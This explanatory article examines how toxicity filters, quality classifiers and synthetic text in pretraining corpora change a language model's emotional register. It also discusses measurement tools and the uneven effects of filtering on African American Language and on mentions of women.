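# How filtering and synthetic textbooks in pretraining affect a language model's emotional register

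## What emotional register is and how data selection can change it

A language model is a program that learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a very large body of text. Its emotional register is the set of emotions that appear in the text it writes, their strength, and how readily they appear. One model may continue a half-finished diary entry with rage or grief, while another continues it in the tone of a self-help leaflet. Part of that difference comes from the training text. Developers remove web text they judge toxic, keep text they judge good, and increasingly add text written by other models. Each choice changes the amount and kind of emotional language the model learns from. No published experiment seems to have varied one of these filters and then measured the whole emotional range of the resulting model, so the evidence is indirect and comes from measurements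 of training corpora, tests of toxic output, and comparisons between finished models.

Psychologists often place emotions on two scales. Valence is how pleasant or unpleasant an emotion is, and arousal is how activated or calm it is. *Psychological Constructs in Shared Semantic Space* (2026) traces the scales to Charles Osgood's work on word meaning in the 1950s and James Russell's later work on affect. *PoKi* (2020), a study of poems by children, gives examples from a widely used word list that scores both from 0 to 1. *Nice* has a valence of .93 and an arousal of .44, while *despair* scores .11 and .79. A model's register can therefore become more cheerful or calmer even if the model uses just as many emotional words.

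### From web crawl to base model

Pretraining is the first and longest stage of training. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes open models pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, then midtrained on 100 billion tokens of more carefully selected data (mathematics, code, question answering), and then trained briefly on long documents. The result is a base model, which post-training on example dialogues and preferences turns into an assistant.

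The boundaries between training stages are loose. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that midtraining has no standard definition, and developers now include instructions and conversations in it. For this reason, *K2-Horizon* (2026), which documents six open models from the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, cautions that its midtraining checkpoints are not directly comparable with other developers' base models. Comparisons of the emotional range of "base models" have the same problem, since some of them have already trained on many assistant dialogues.

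The raw material is mostly Common Crawl, a public archive of about 250 billion web pages. Preparation usually goes like this:

1. Basic cleaning extracts the main text from each page, keeps the wanted languages, blocks known bad addresses, and deletes duplicates and repetitive junk.
2. A toxicity filter, either a word list or a classifier, removes documents that it marks as profane, insulting, threatening or sexually explicit.
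3. A quality classifier scores the remaining documents by their likeness to chosen good text or by their educational value, and developers drop the low scorers.
4. Developers add synthetic text, which other language models have written or rephrased.

*JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) follows nearly this order, with a classifier for sensitive content between the standard filters and the quality models. *AICC* (2025) instead applies its address and keyword blacklists after its quality rules. *K2-V2* (2025) lists seven cleaning steps for Common Crawl, which include address blocking but no separate toxicity classifier. The synthetic share can be very large. *K2-Horizon* uses about 10 trillion synthetic tokens, and its main corpus has 22 trillion tokens.

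### Four things that go by the name of emotion

A model *expresses* emotion when it writes emotional text, such as an angry letter or a delighted reply. It *recognises* emotion when it can correctly identify the emotion in text someone else wrote. *Fluent but Unfeeling* (2025) tests recognition by hiding the emotion word in people's own accounts of how they felt and asking 14 models to supply it. A model could do well on this test and still write flat prose.

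A model *represents* emotion when its internal activations carry information about it. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, explain why pretraining should produce such representations. A frustrated customer phrases a reply differently from a satisfied one, so a model predicts the reply better if it tracks the customer's mood. They found such representations, which they call emotion vectors, for 171 emotion concepts in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that the emotion need not be the model's own. A model can represent fear and assign it to a character in a story or to the user.

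Such findings might also concern words more than emotions. A probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's activations) that responds to "I am furious" may have detected anger or only the word *furious*. *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) addresses this problem with short stories that contain no emotion words. In one, a father finds his daughter's college fund empty and his brother's signature on the withdrawal form. He picks up the phone, puts it down, and picks it up again. A matched neutral version has the same people and papers, but the fund has grown by four percent. In Keeman's earlier work on six models, including three base models, probes separated emotional stories of this type from their neutral versions without error, so the representation does not depend on emotion words.

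The fourth thing is *feeling*, and Sofroniew and colleagues explicitly make no claim that the model has subjective experience. The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, think that even the phrase "functional emotions" goes too far. Fear narrows people's attention and speeds up their decisions, but Goldenberg and Gross see no such changes in a model whose representations only alter which text comes next. Data selection can affect expression, recognition and representation, but we can't tell from the make-up of a training corpus whether a model feels anything.

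### What a filter does to the mix

Albalak, Elazar and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models*, break every selection method into a function that scores a document and a rule that turns the score into a decision. Often the rule is a threshold. Sometimes it keeps the document with a probability that depends on the score. Both cases fit one formula. Let $p(x)$ be the share of document $x$ in the raw pool and $r(x)$ the probability that the filter keeps it. The new distribution is

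$$q(x) = \frac{p(x)\,r(x)}{\sum_y p(y)\,r(y)},$$

or, for short, $q(x) \propto p(x)\,r(x)$. The denominator is the fraction of the whole pool that survives, and dividing by it makes the new shares add up to one. With a threshold, $r$ is 0 or 1. If developers repeat favoured documents, $r$ becomes the expected number of copies and can exceed 1.

In an invented example, 10% of a million documents are strongly emotional, and a filter keeps 20% of these and 50% of the rest. That leaves 20,000 emotional documents and 450,000 others, so the emotional share falls from 10% to about 4.3%.

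Before filtering, the odds of drawing an emotional document are 1 to 9. The filter multiplies them by the ratio of the two keep rates, 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, which gives 1 to 22.5. Only this ratio affects how the emotional share changes. Discarding half of all documents at random shrinks the corpus without changing its register, whereas a filter that removes few documents can change it a lot if the ratio is far from 1. The ratios of successive filters multiply, so a second filter with the same ratio among the survivors of the first would lower the emotional share to about 1.7%. The order of the filters varies a lot between developers, but it does not affect the final mix if each filter judges each document without reference to the others.

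The overall share of emotional text can hide a change in which emotions it contains. Suppose that half of the emotional documents are angry and half are grieving, and that the filter keeps 5% of the angry ones and 35% of the grieving ones. The filter still keeps 20% of emotional documents overall, and they still make up 4.3% of the filtered corpus. But anger has fallen from 5% of the corpus to about 0.5%, while grief has fallen only from 5% to 3.7%. A model trained on the filtered corpus would lean towards sadness rather than anger.

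Adding synthetic text dilutes the share of strongly emotional documents. If half of the final mix is synthetic and contains no such documents, their share falls from 4.3% to 2.1%. The formula doesn't cover line-level cleaning or rephrasing, because they change the document $x$ itself, not only its chance of being kept.

### Default frequency and ability on demand

A base model given an empty prompt produces roughly the same mix of text as its training data. In the example, about 4% of its samples would be strongly emotional, compared with 10% if it had been trained on the raw pool. A model can produce emotional text less often without having become worse at emotion.

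Suppose the filter treats all strongly emotional documents alike. Then $r$ is the same for each of them and cancels out within the group:

$$q(x \mid \text{emotional}) = p(x \mid \text{emotional}).$$

In this idealised case, the filter leaves the proportions of furious letters, elegies and love poems among emotional documents unchanged. A prompt that opens with the first lines of a furious letter identifies the document as emotional, and the right continuation is then the same as it would have been without the filter. The filter therefore changes how often emotion appears by default, but not what a suitable prompt can elicit.

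How far real filters are from the ideal case has to be measured. For common emotions, the amount of text left after filtering is probably not the main difficulty. The annotated web corpus in *K2-Horizon* has 7.75 billion documents, and the invented keep rates applied to a pool of that size would still leave 155 million strongly emotional ones. The difficulty is greater when $r$ is zero or close to it for a particular kind of text, such as anger with swearing in it. A model might still produce such text by combining what it learned from similar text, but it would have few or no direct examples. Albalak and colleagues also observe that models generally do well on text from dense regions of the training distribution, which suggests that removing text from a region makes a model less skilled there well before the region is empty. *K2-Horizon* adds synthetic data partly to widen a model's "support",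 meaning roughly what it can produce at all, on the hypothesis that a base model with broader support is better prepared for post-training.

Sampling from neutral prompts measures how often a model expresses an emotion by default. Measuring its ability to express that emotion requires a prompt that calls for it. The two results can differ and both be correct.

### Measuring emotion in text

The simplest tool is a word list. For *Crowdsourcing a Word–Emotion Association Lexicon*, Mohammad and Turney (2013) paid online workers to say which words go with joy, sadness, anger, fear, trust, disgust, surprise and anticipation. The resulting NRC Emotion Lexicon now covers about 14,000 English words, and counting them takes little compute even in an enormous corpus. However, the lexicon records associations rather than meanings. People connect *party* with joy, for example, though the word does not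 mean joy. Mohammad (2020), in *Practical and Ethical Considerations in the Effective use of Emotion and Sentiment Lexicons*, therefore advises researchers to make claims about the use of emotion words, to compare one large body of text with another, and to infer nothing about single sentences. The list fails on Keeman's stories, where the emotional versions contain slightly fewer listed words than the neutral ones (6.0% against 7.1%). A word count will therefore show when a filter removes open declarations of feeling, but not whether it removes understated grief.

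Sentiment scores reduce a text to one number between negative and positive. VADER, a popular scorer that combines word values with a few rules, gave Keeman's stories of rage a median score just above zero and his stories of amazement a clearly negative one. It got the direction wrong for six of the eight emotions. A net score can also hide changes when positive and negative sentiment rise together. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026), both roughly doubled when language models revised student essays, a change that a net score could miss almost entirely.

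Emotion classifiers are neural networks that learn from labelled examples and take context into account. Their labels are shakier than they look. GoEmotions, a common training set, consists of 58,011 Reddit comments with 27 emotion labels plus neutral, and *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reports that the annotators fully agreed on only 13.6% of them. Öhman and Koufakou (2026), in *Fear Is Not Always Fear*, ran classifiers with different training sets on the same 2,765 texts. One flagged 71% as fearful and another 8%. Yet the two ranked the texts almost identically (a rank correlation of .90), so the absolute percentage means little, while a comparison of two corpora with one classifier can still be informative. For surprise even that breaks down: two classifiers gave opposite answers about which of two tweet collections contained more of it. Classifiers also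 lean on explicit wording. The one that Keeman tried did assign more emotion to the emotional stories than to their twins, but it named the right emotion in 5.2% of cases, against 82.5% for texts that contained emotion words. (Some of that gap may come from fitting seven labels to eight emotions.)

Toxicity scores, from tools such as Detoxify and Google's Perspective API, estimate how rude or hateful a text will seem to readers. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) compared both tools with human ratings of 521 sentences on a scale from 1 to 7. On average, Detoxify scored 1.03 points below the human ratings and Perspective 0.82 points below, although part of this gap may come from converting a probability into a severity rating. The bigger limitation for studying emotional register is that toxicity and emotion only partly overlap. A cold insult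 can score high and a heartbroken letter near zero, so a drop in toxicity after filtering doesn't show whether the amount of grief or joy changed.

Lastly, a researcher can use a language model as a judge. *Lost Before Translation* (2026) has the judge rate emotional intensity from 1, for a purely factual text, to 7, for overwhelming emotion, and lists capital letters and exclamation marks among the signs of a 7. This scale favours loud emotion, so the father with the phone might not score very high. Judges otherwise do rather well. In tests by Vaugrante and Hagendorff, their sentiment ratings differed from human ratings by 0.07 points on average, and their toxicity ratings were much closer to human ratings than those of dedicated classifiers. But the test items were single sentences written by another model, and such sentences are tidier than web pages. Changing the rating scale alone could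 also shift a judge's bias by up to 0.93 points. The choice of judge model mattered more than any other design decision, so scores from studies with different judges are hard to compare.

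## Toxicity filters and the emotional text they remove

The simplest toxicity filter is a list of forbidden words. Google researchers used one, the "List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, or Otherwise Bad Words", to clean C4, a corpus of English web pages from a 2019 snapshot of Common Crawl. They removed every page that contained even one word on the list, regardless of the page's length or whether the word appeared in an insult, a joke, a love scene or a medical leaflet.

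Long texts fare badly under this rule. Suppose that each word of a text has the same small chance $\varepsilon$ of being on the list. A text of $n$ words then survives with probability

$$(1-\varepsilon)^n \approx e^{-\varepsilon n}.$$

If one word in every 10,000 is on the list, a filter that deletes any text containing a listed word keeps a 500-word page 95% of the time and an 80,000-word novel about three times in 10,000. (The real gap is smaller because swearing comes in clusters.) C4 also appears to have lost more of its long pages. *Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente and colleagues, 2025) counts 395 million pages in the version without the word list and 365 million in the version with it, a loss of about 8%. But *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) reports that the list left only 78.6% of the data in its copy of C4. If that figure measures the amount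 of text, the deleted pages were nearly three times as long as the average page. Stories and personal essays tend to be long, so the list probably removes a larger share of them than of pages overall.

The other common filter is a classifier, such as Google's Perspective API. Annotators read comments from online forums and marked those that contained profanity, insults, threats or attacks on identity groups. A model then learned to predict their marks from the text. It scores each new document from 0 (unlikely to be toxic) to 1 (very likely), and the developer drops every document above a chosen threshold, so a lower threshold removes more text. Perspective's documentation recommends thresholds from 0.3 to 0.9, depending on the purpose.

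A classifier can in principle tell a threat from a quotation of one, which a word list can't. But it has trouble with long text because it was trained on short comments. When Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) tested Perspective on whole web pages in *Towards Safer Pretraining*, they split each page into 500-character pieces and took the highest score. With that scoring, one furious paragraph can be enough to filter out a whole page, as one word can be with a word list.

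It is hard to find out which filters were applied to current models' training data. For *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) reviewed 55 technical reports on language models. They found toxicity classifiers in the reports on Qwen, Gemma and OLMo's corpus Dolma, and word rules or similar heuristics in those on T5, Falcon and also Gemma. They found no mention of a filter for harmful text for GPT-4, Claude, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-2 and several others. Older reports often came with the filtering code or the data, while recent ones tend to include a general sentence about removing unsafe content.

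### Twenty-eight small models

In the main experiment on how these filters affect a model, now several years old, Longpre and colleagues pretrained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters each on different versions of C4 and the Pile. The Pile combines 22 sources, including books, code and research papers. For C4, they started from the version that had not been filtered with the word list, so that they could test the list as one filter among others. These models are tiny by today's standards, so the direction of each effect is a better guide to current models than its size.

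To measure toxic generation, the researchers gave each model the openings of web texts, some toxic and some not, and had it write 25 continuations of each. They then counted the openings for which at least one continuation scored 0.5 or more on Perspective. They also used a set of prompts that mentioned genders, races and religions. To measure recognition, they fine-tuned each model (trained it further) on labelled examples of hateful and offensive text and tested how well it separated these from harmless text. They also fine-tuned the models to answer questions and tested them on about thirty question-answering datasets. The table gives the results for C4 as percentage changes relative to a model trained on all of C4.

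| Filter | Data kept | Toxic generation | Recognition of toxic text | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, threshold 0.95 | 98% | 0.0 | −0.7 | +0.2 |
| Perspective, threshold 0.9 | 95% | −9.0 | −0.9 | −0.7 |
| Perspective, threshold 0.7 | 86% | −23.8 | −1.6 | −1.2 |
| Perspective, threshold 0.5 | 76% | −35.0 | −1.8 | −2.0 |
| Perspective, threshold 0.3 | 61% | −52.1 | −5.2 | −2.7 |
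| Word list | 79% | −25.6 | −1.8 | not reported |
| Inverse filter (drops the *least* toxic text) | 92% | +15.6 | +1.4 | +1.7 |

The strictest filter halved toxic generation on average, but its effect depended on the prompt. The share of harmless openings with at least one toxic continuation fell by more than half, from 41.8% to 19.8%. For toxic openings, the share fell by about a third, from 84.6% to 55.0%. On the Pile, the falls were 29% for harmless openings and only 12% for toxic ones. Filtering therefore reduced how often models produced toxic text by default more than it reduced their ability to produce it when prompted. Mendu and colleagues saw a similar contrast in six newer base models from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Mistral families. On their own set of prompts, these models produced harmful text after about 10% of safe openings and 76% of toxic ones.

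A model trained on no document above 0.3 can still write text that scores above 0.5. One likely reason is that Longpre and colleagues filtered by the score of the whole document, so a hostile passage inside a long and otherwise calm text could have stayed in the training data. The model can also produce hostile text by combining what it learned from milder text.

Perspective both selected the training documents and graded the output, which weakens the measurement. Some of the fall in toxicity may show only that the models stopped producing the signs of it that Perspective detects. The word list offers a partial check, since it works without Perspective and still cut toxic generation by a quarter. But the list consists largely of rude words, which Perspective also responds to. A model that had moved from open insults to polite contempt could score as less toxic on this test.

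For a given loss of data, the classifier reduced toxic generation more than the list did. At a threshold of 0.5, it removed slightly more of C4 than the list (24% against 21%) but reduced toxic generation by 35% instead of 26%. On the Pile, the two achieved nearly the same reduction, but the list removed 29% of the data and the classifier 19%. The list evidently removed much text that had little to do with toxic output.

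Filtering reduced the models' ability to recognise toxic text by less than 2% at every setting except the strictest. At that setting, most of the loss came from DynaHate, a collection of hateful posts that people wrote to be difficult for classifiers. The score on its hardest round fell from 84.2 to 75.6, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. The score on ToxiGen, a set of subtle statements about minorities, fell only from 91.1 to 90.2. All of these models had extra training on labelled toxic text before the test, but it did not fully make up for the strictest filtering.

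The strictest toxicity filter made question answering 2.7% worse on average, even though the questions had nothing to do with toxicity. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the models may have done worse because they had less data, but that can't be the full explanation, because their quality filters removed as much or more and improved the results. The inverse filter, which removed the 8% of C4 with the lowest toxicity scores, also made the model better at answering questions, as well as at recognising toxic text. Longpre and colleagues concluded that developers should keep toxic text in pretraining and deal with toxic output afterwards. Other researchers have since gone further and added text from the forum 4chan.

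### Why quality filtering did not make the models politer

In Longpre and colleagues' experiments, filtering for good writing did not remove much abusive text. They applied the quality classifier used for Google's PaLM and GLaM models, which scores a page by how much its words resemble those of Wikipedia, books and a few selected websites. They removed the lowest-scoring pages at four levels of strictness, keeping between 91% and 46% of C4. Average question-answering results improved by 0.7% to 2.5% and recognition of toxic text by up to 1.8%, but toxic generation increased by 7% to 11%.

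That increase is probably smaller than it looks. In one of the study's tables, 3.9% of the unfiltered C4 model's continuations of the prompts about gender, race and religion were toxic, but another table gives 3.4%. The quality results use the lower figure as their baseline. With the higher one, the increase is only 3% to 6%. Longpre and colleagues also trained only one model per setting, and a filter that removed the *highest*-quality pages raised toxic generation too, by nearly 10%. So quality filtering failed to reduce toxic output, but the evidence that it makes models much more toxic is weak. The strict toxicity filters had far too large an effect for the same doubt to apply.

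Stranisci and Hardmeier later found consistent evidence in the data itself. They trained two quality classifiers in the same style and applied them to Common Crawl sentences that mention well-known people. The classifier modelled on Wikipedia kept 85% of all sentences and about 90% of those that a word list or toxicity classifier had flagged as harmful. The one modelled on OpenWebText (pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted) kept 55% of all sentences and 69% of the harmful ones, which raised the harmful share of the remaining text by about a quarter.

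The conference version of *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney et al., 2024) compares each source in the Pile with the average. Books score 1.9 times the average on quality. They also score 4.3 times the average on profanity, 4.1 times on sexually explicit content and 3.5 times on toxicity, the highest of any source on all three. Novels contain villains, quarrels, soldiers and sex, and their prose is well edited. Across C4, documents with high toxicity scores had slightly higher quality scores than the average document and were 2.5 times as long.

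When Longpre and colleagues removed books from the Pile, toxic generation fell by 6.2% and toxicity recognition by 1.3%. Average question-answering performance fell by 2.7%, as much as under the strictest toxicity filter, although books made up only 7% of the data. Removing Wikipedia, only 2% of the Pile, raised toxic generation by 4.2%. These tests are noisy, so a change of that size in one model is suggestive at best, but removing neutral text would be expected to cause an increase.

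The books matter more for emotional register than the toxicity figures. Fiction is one of the few kinds of text in which people rage, grieve and desire at length and in context, and a toxicity filter that works on whole documents rates fiction among the most toxic material in the corpus.

### Which emotions a toxicity score tracks

Toxicity and emotion only partly overlap, probably in anger and contempt, which people often express as insults, threats or profanity. Word lists also catch expressions of sexual feeling. Both filters are much less likely to remove quiet sadness, tenderness, relief and joy, and Keeman's story about the college fund would presumably pass both. These are inferences from how the filters work. Running an emotion classifier on the documents kept and removed would test them directly.

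The word list seems to catch sexual text much more than angry text. In the Common Crawl sentences that Stranisci and Hardmeier examined, the five most common words from the list were "sex", "porn", "nude" and two slang words for parts of the body. A second lexicon, made for finding hate speech, most often matched terms such as "slave" and "blacks", and the phrase "married to". Many of the sentences it matched must be ordinary history or biography.

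Mendu and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o label a million pages each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb, another cleaned web corpus, separating pages that promote or contain harm from pages that merely discuss it. Comparing Common Crawl with C4 gives a rough picture of web text before and after cleaning. Harmful sexual pages (mostly pornography) made up 2.2% of Common Crawl and 0.5% of C4, while harmful pages of hate and violence made up 0.2% of Common Crawl and 0.3% of C4. Using the keep-rate ratio from the first section, these shares look as if C4's cleaning kept harmful sexual pages at about a fifth of the rate of other pages, and harmful pages of hate and violence at no lower a rate than the rest.

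This comparison is rough because C4 went through other cleaning steps besides the word list, the pages come from different crawls, and the labelling prompt was only moderately accurate on hate (73% of the pages it flagged were hateful, and it found 61% of the hateful pages). Even so, it is evidence against the idea that the word list mainly removes anger from a corpus, and plenty of hostile writing contains no rude words for the list to match.

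Sentiment scores show that toxicity is different from negative emotion. Despite their profanity, the books in the Pile have the same average sentiment as the Pile as a whole, according to charts by Longpre and colleagues. The same is true of the social category (such as film subtitles, chat logs and emails), which has 1.7 times the average profanity. If toxicity scores tracked negative emotion in general, both sources should have had lower average sentiment. They may still contain both more joy and more misery than the rest of the Pile, which a net sentiment score would hide.

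A comparison across years is weak evidence in the other direction. The study includes models trained on C4 snapshots from 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022, mainly to show that a model does worse on tests from years far from its training data. The two older snapshots have about 1.3 times the toxicity of the 2019 one and roughly 0.9 times its sentiment score, so the more toxic snapshots were also slightly less positive. But the web changed in many ways over that time, and figures for whole sources or whole years are poor evidence of the emotional tone of the individual pages that a filter deletes.

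Despair is harder to filter correctly than anger. Mendu and colleagues warn that keyword filters confuse harmful text with serious discussion, so a medical article on suicide prevention may be removed because it contains the term "self-harm". Such a filter could also remove accounts of depression and recovery along with material that encourages suicide. Perspective seems to make the opposite mistake and miss harmful text. On 491 web pages labelled by two experts, it found only 51% of the harmful ones. Mendu and colleagues attribute this to its training, which dealt mainly with hate, sexual content and bias, while their set also covered self-harm, illegal activity and misinformation. They do not report the result by type of harm, but Perspective would probably miss a despairing text without swearing or abuse, and might catch the same text if it contained a few curses.

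Word-list filters can also remove affectionate text that contains swearing. Deas and colleagues found a page in C4 in which a fan declares long loyalty to a rap group, using a swear word to mean "enjoying". The page stayed in the corpus because someone had replaced most of the word with asterisks. If the word had been spelled out, the filter would have removed the whole page. Friendly swearing is common in casual writing, and a word list removes it as thoroughly as it removes abuse.

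If these inferences are right, a model trained on filtered text should produce less heated writing, whether hostile or erotic, and lose little of its sorrow or contentment. In the terms of the first section, arousal would fall more clearly than valence would rise. The size of this effect depends on the filter. Stranisci and Hardmeier ran three toxicity classifiers on the same sentences. At a strict cut-off of 0.8, Perspective flagged 459 sentences, profanity-check (which the makers of the Pile had used) flagged 2,155, and Dolma's classifier flagged 2,649. Only 36% of the sentences flagged by Dolma's classifier were also flagged by profanity-check, so two developers can both report using a "toxicity filter" and have removed largely different text.

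### African American Language

Emotional expression also depends on who is writing, and filters do not treat all writers alike. The best-studied case is African American Language, the rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans use. Deas and colleagues searched 12 open training corpora for it with a classifier that estimates which group's English a text's wording resembles. It made up only 0.18% of documents in the lightly filtered RedPajama-v2, 0.007% in the original RedPajama, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which contains only pages that scored high for educational value.

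C4 exists with and without the word list filter, so comparing the two versions shows the effect of the list by itself. The classifier assigned 447,032 pages to African American Language without the list and 280,604 with it. The list therefore removed 37% of these pages, compared with 8% of pages overall. Leaving out a form of *to be*, as in "he running", was also one of the most frequent grammatical features before filtering and much rarer in the pages that remained.

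Deas and colleagues then tested 16 automated filters, including language identifiers, quality classifiers and toxicity classifiers, on equal numbers of RedPajama-v2 web texts in African American Language and White Mainstream English. Thirteen filters gave lower scores to the African American Language texts, so they are more likely to remove those texts. Surprisingly, two of the three exceptions were quality filters that use Wikipedia as a model of good writing.

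This result is uncertain because the classifier that picked the texts is unreliable on web pages. When three native speakers checked texts it had picked from C4, they found features of African American Language in 45% of those with a probability of 0.5 to 0.6, but in only 23% of those with the highest probability. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The filter comparison used texts with a probability of at least 0.8, so some of the texts that the filters marked down may simply have been junk. The 37% figure for the word list has the same problem.

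A second test avoids the problem by using texts of known origin: transcripts of natural conversation, hip hop lyrics, and tweets from an established research collection. Eleven of the 16 filters were most likely to keep the conversations, and 12 were more likely to keep the tweets than the lyrics. This ranking would be expected if the filters react to profanity and unusual spelling. The lyrics also express the most stylised and intense feeling of the three, often combining boasts, threats and mourning in the same song. However, the test did not measure emotion, so the filters may have been reacting to form alone.

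The preference for conversation has little practical effect, because transcripts of everyday speech are rare on the web. About 12% of the pages of supposed African American Language in C4 share long strings of words with hip hop lyrics. Of the texts in which the native speakers found the right features, they thought 51% were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of these did not seem to be written by a person, and others came from company accounts that imitated the style to sell something. The annotators also judged 29% of the texts in the filtered corpus inappropriate for a model to reproduce. The filter lowered that figure, as intended, but could not catch disguised spellings.

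Such a corpus contains few examples of how Black Americans write to each other when they are happy, worried or bereaved, and many more of how they sound in songs and in other people's imitations. A model trained on it probably associates African American English with performance and aggression, and writes ordinary feeling in the mainstream variety. This too is an inference, because Deas and colleagues did not train any models. Adding more African American English to the corpus would not by itself settle how the model should write. Deas and colleagues cite a study in which African American users preferred chatbots that answered in White Mainstream English, and people may want a model to understand a way of speaking without using it.

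### Women and men in the removed text

Stranisci and Hardmeier looked at gender and origin. They took five samples of about 100,000 pages from a 2024 crawl and matched the people mentioned on each page to a database of 10.8 million people from Wikidata. They then counted, sentence by sentence, how many mentions each filter would remove.

Nearly every toxicity filter removed a larger share of mentions of women than of men. The C4 word list removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Among people from minorities or with origins in formerly colonised countries, it removed 3.0% of mentions of women and 1.6% of mentions of men. Dolma's classifier removed 0.9% of mentions of Western women and 0.3% of mentions of Western men. With Perspective at its strict cut-off, the difference between women and men was negligible.

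Pornography accounts for part of the gap. Among Western women, the filters removed pornographic actors most often, though this occupation isn't among the common ones in the unfiltered pages. Among women in the other group, models were over-represented in the same way. Stranisci and Hardmeier acknowledge that removing such sentences isn't necessarily a loss. But the filters can't separate pornography from other writing about women's bodies. Sentences about sexual health, childbirth or assault, subjects people write about with strong feeling, are likely to contain some of the same words.

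These percentages are small partly because the test removed individual sentences, whereas in actual use the word list removes entire pages. Still, the two quality classifiers in the same test removed far more, between 11% and 45% of mentions depending on the group and the classifier, and they removed more mentions of men than of women. A filter not designed to target harm or emotion can therefore change a corpus much more than a toxicity filter does.

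## Quality classifiers that favour encyclopedic text

Quality classifiers, which sometimes remove nine-tenths of a corpus, mostly follow one of two designs. A reference-corpus classifier learns to tell Wikipedia articles and books from ordinary web pages. An educational classifier learns to predict the grades a large language model gave a sample of pages for their teaching value. Neither measures emotion, but people mostly write about their feelings in blogs, comments, letters and stories, which seldom resemble encyclopedia articles or lessons.

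### Wikipedia and books as the standard

OpenAI filtered GPT-3's web text with a reference-corpus classifier similar to the PaLM one that Longpre and colleagues used. *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022) rebuilds OpenAI's filter from its published description. The positive examples are 80 million words each from Wikipedia, a collection of books and OpenWebText, and the negative examples are 240 million words from random Common Crawl pages. The classifier uses only the words and short word sequences on a page to compute $f(x)$, the estimated probability that page $x$ comes from the reference text.

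The negative examples are ordinary web pages, and many of them are not bad. *Prior-based Noisy Text Data Filtering* (2025) makes this point about a newer classifier that also uses random web text as its negative examples. This removes the need for people to label poor pages, but much of the text is well formed. A low score therefore means only that a page is typical of the web. A well-written blog post about a divorce could score low because it uses the same vocabulary as other blog posts.

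Xie, Santurkar and colleagues (2023), in *Data Selection for Language Models via Importance Resampling*, explain how GPT-3 and PaLM turned the score into a decision. For each page the filter draws a random number $\beta$ from a Pareto distribution, usually with shape parameter 9, and keeps the page if $f(x) > 1-\beta$. With the version of the distribution that starts at zero, the probability of keeping a page is

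$$r(x) = P(\beta > 1 - f(x)) = (2 - f(x))^{-9}.$$

This is the $r(x)$ in the first section's formula. The filter always keeps a page with a score of 1, but it keeps only 42% of pages that score 0.9, 2.6% of those that score 0.5, and 0.2% of those that score 0. Because the selection is random, some pages get through at every score, but a page has a good chance only if it closely resembles the reference text.

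Xie and colleagues point out that this rule gives no guarantee that the selected text will be distributed like the reference text. Their own method, importance resampling, aims for that directly. It counts words and pairs of adjacent words in the reference text and in the raw pool, and sorts them into 10,000 buckets. Each page then gets the weight

$$w(x) = \prod_j \left(\frac{p_j}{q_j}\right)^{z_j(x)},$$

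where $z_j(x)$ is how often bucket $j$ occurs on the page, and $p_j$ and $q_j$ are its frequencies in the reference text and the raw pool. The method draws pages with probabilities proportional to their weights. Suppose, to invent a case, that "lol" is ten times rarer in the reference text than in the pool. Every "lol" then divides a page's weight by ten, and three of them divide it by a thousand, whatever else is on the page. The same arithmetic can work in favour of emotional text, since a word like "wept" may well be more common in novels than on the web.

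When Xie and colleagues used Wikipedia and books as the reference, their method picked visibly more formal text from the Pile than random selection did. The samples they print are mostly fragments of news and biography, with a few that could come from stories. The researchers call using formal text as a stand-in for quality "just a heuristic".

They also trained small models on the selected text and tested them on tasks including SST-2, in which a model must tell positive film reviews from negative ones. After fine-tuning, the model trained on resampled text scored 90.5%, the one trained on randomly chosen text 90.1%, and the one trained on text from a GPT-3-style classifier 88.9%. Repeated runs varied by 0.4 to 1 point, so the differences are small. Selecting formal text had little effect on how well these models recognised sentiment, at least after fine-tuning. The models were BERT-type,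 which fill in missing words and do not write continuations, so the result does not show whether selection changes the emotion a model expresses in its writing.

### Grading the web for educational value

The best-documented educational classifier is the one behind FineWeb-Edu, which Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, built at the company Hugging Face. They began with FineWeb, a corpus of 15 trillion tokens from 96 Common Crawl snapshots. Llama 3 70B, a language model from Meta, graded 460,000 of its pages from 0 to 5. The instructions award points one at a time:

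1. The page contains some basic information relevant to educational topics.
2. It addresses elements of education, perhaps superficially or in a disorganised way.
3. It is suitable for educational use and introduces key concepts from school curricula.
4. It resembles a textbook chapter or tutorial for pupils up to grade school.
5. It is outstanding for teaching at that level and contains nothing non-educational or too complex.

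Penedo and colleagues aimed the scale at schoolchildren so that Llama would not favour highly technical pages such as research abstracts. The instructions do not penalise emotion, but every point depends on usefulness for teaching, so even a beautifully written eulogy or love letter can score zero. A poem with a teacher's commentary would probably score higher than the poem alone.

Grading all of FineWeb with a 70-billion-parameter model would have been too expensive, so Penedo and colleagues trained a much smaller one to predict the grades. It consists of an existing text-embedding model, which turns a page into a list of numbers, and a linear formula that turns those numbers into a score. They trained the formula on 410,000 of the grades and tested it on the other 50,000. At a threshold of 3, its F1 score (a measure that combines missed pages and false alarms) was 82%. The embedding model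 reads only 512 tokens, so the score of a long page depends only on its opening unless someone splits the page into pieces. A memoir might therefore score higher if it opens with a historical date than if it opens with a quarrel.

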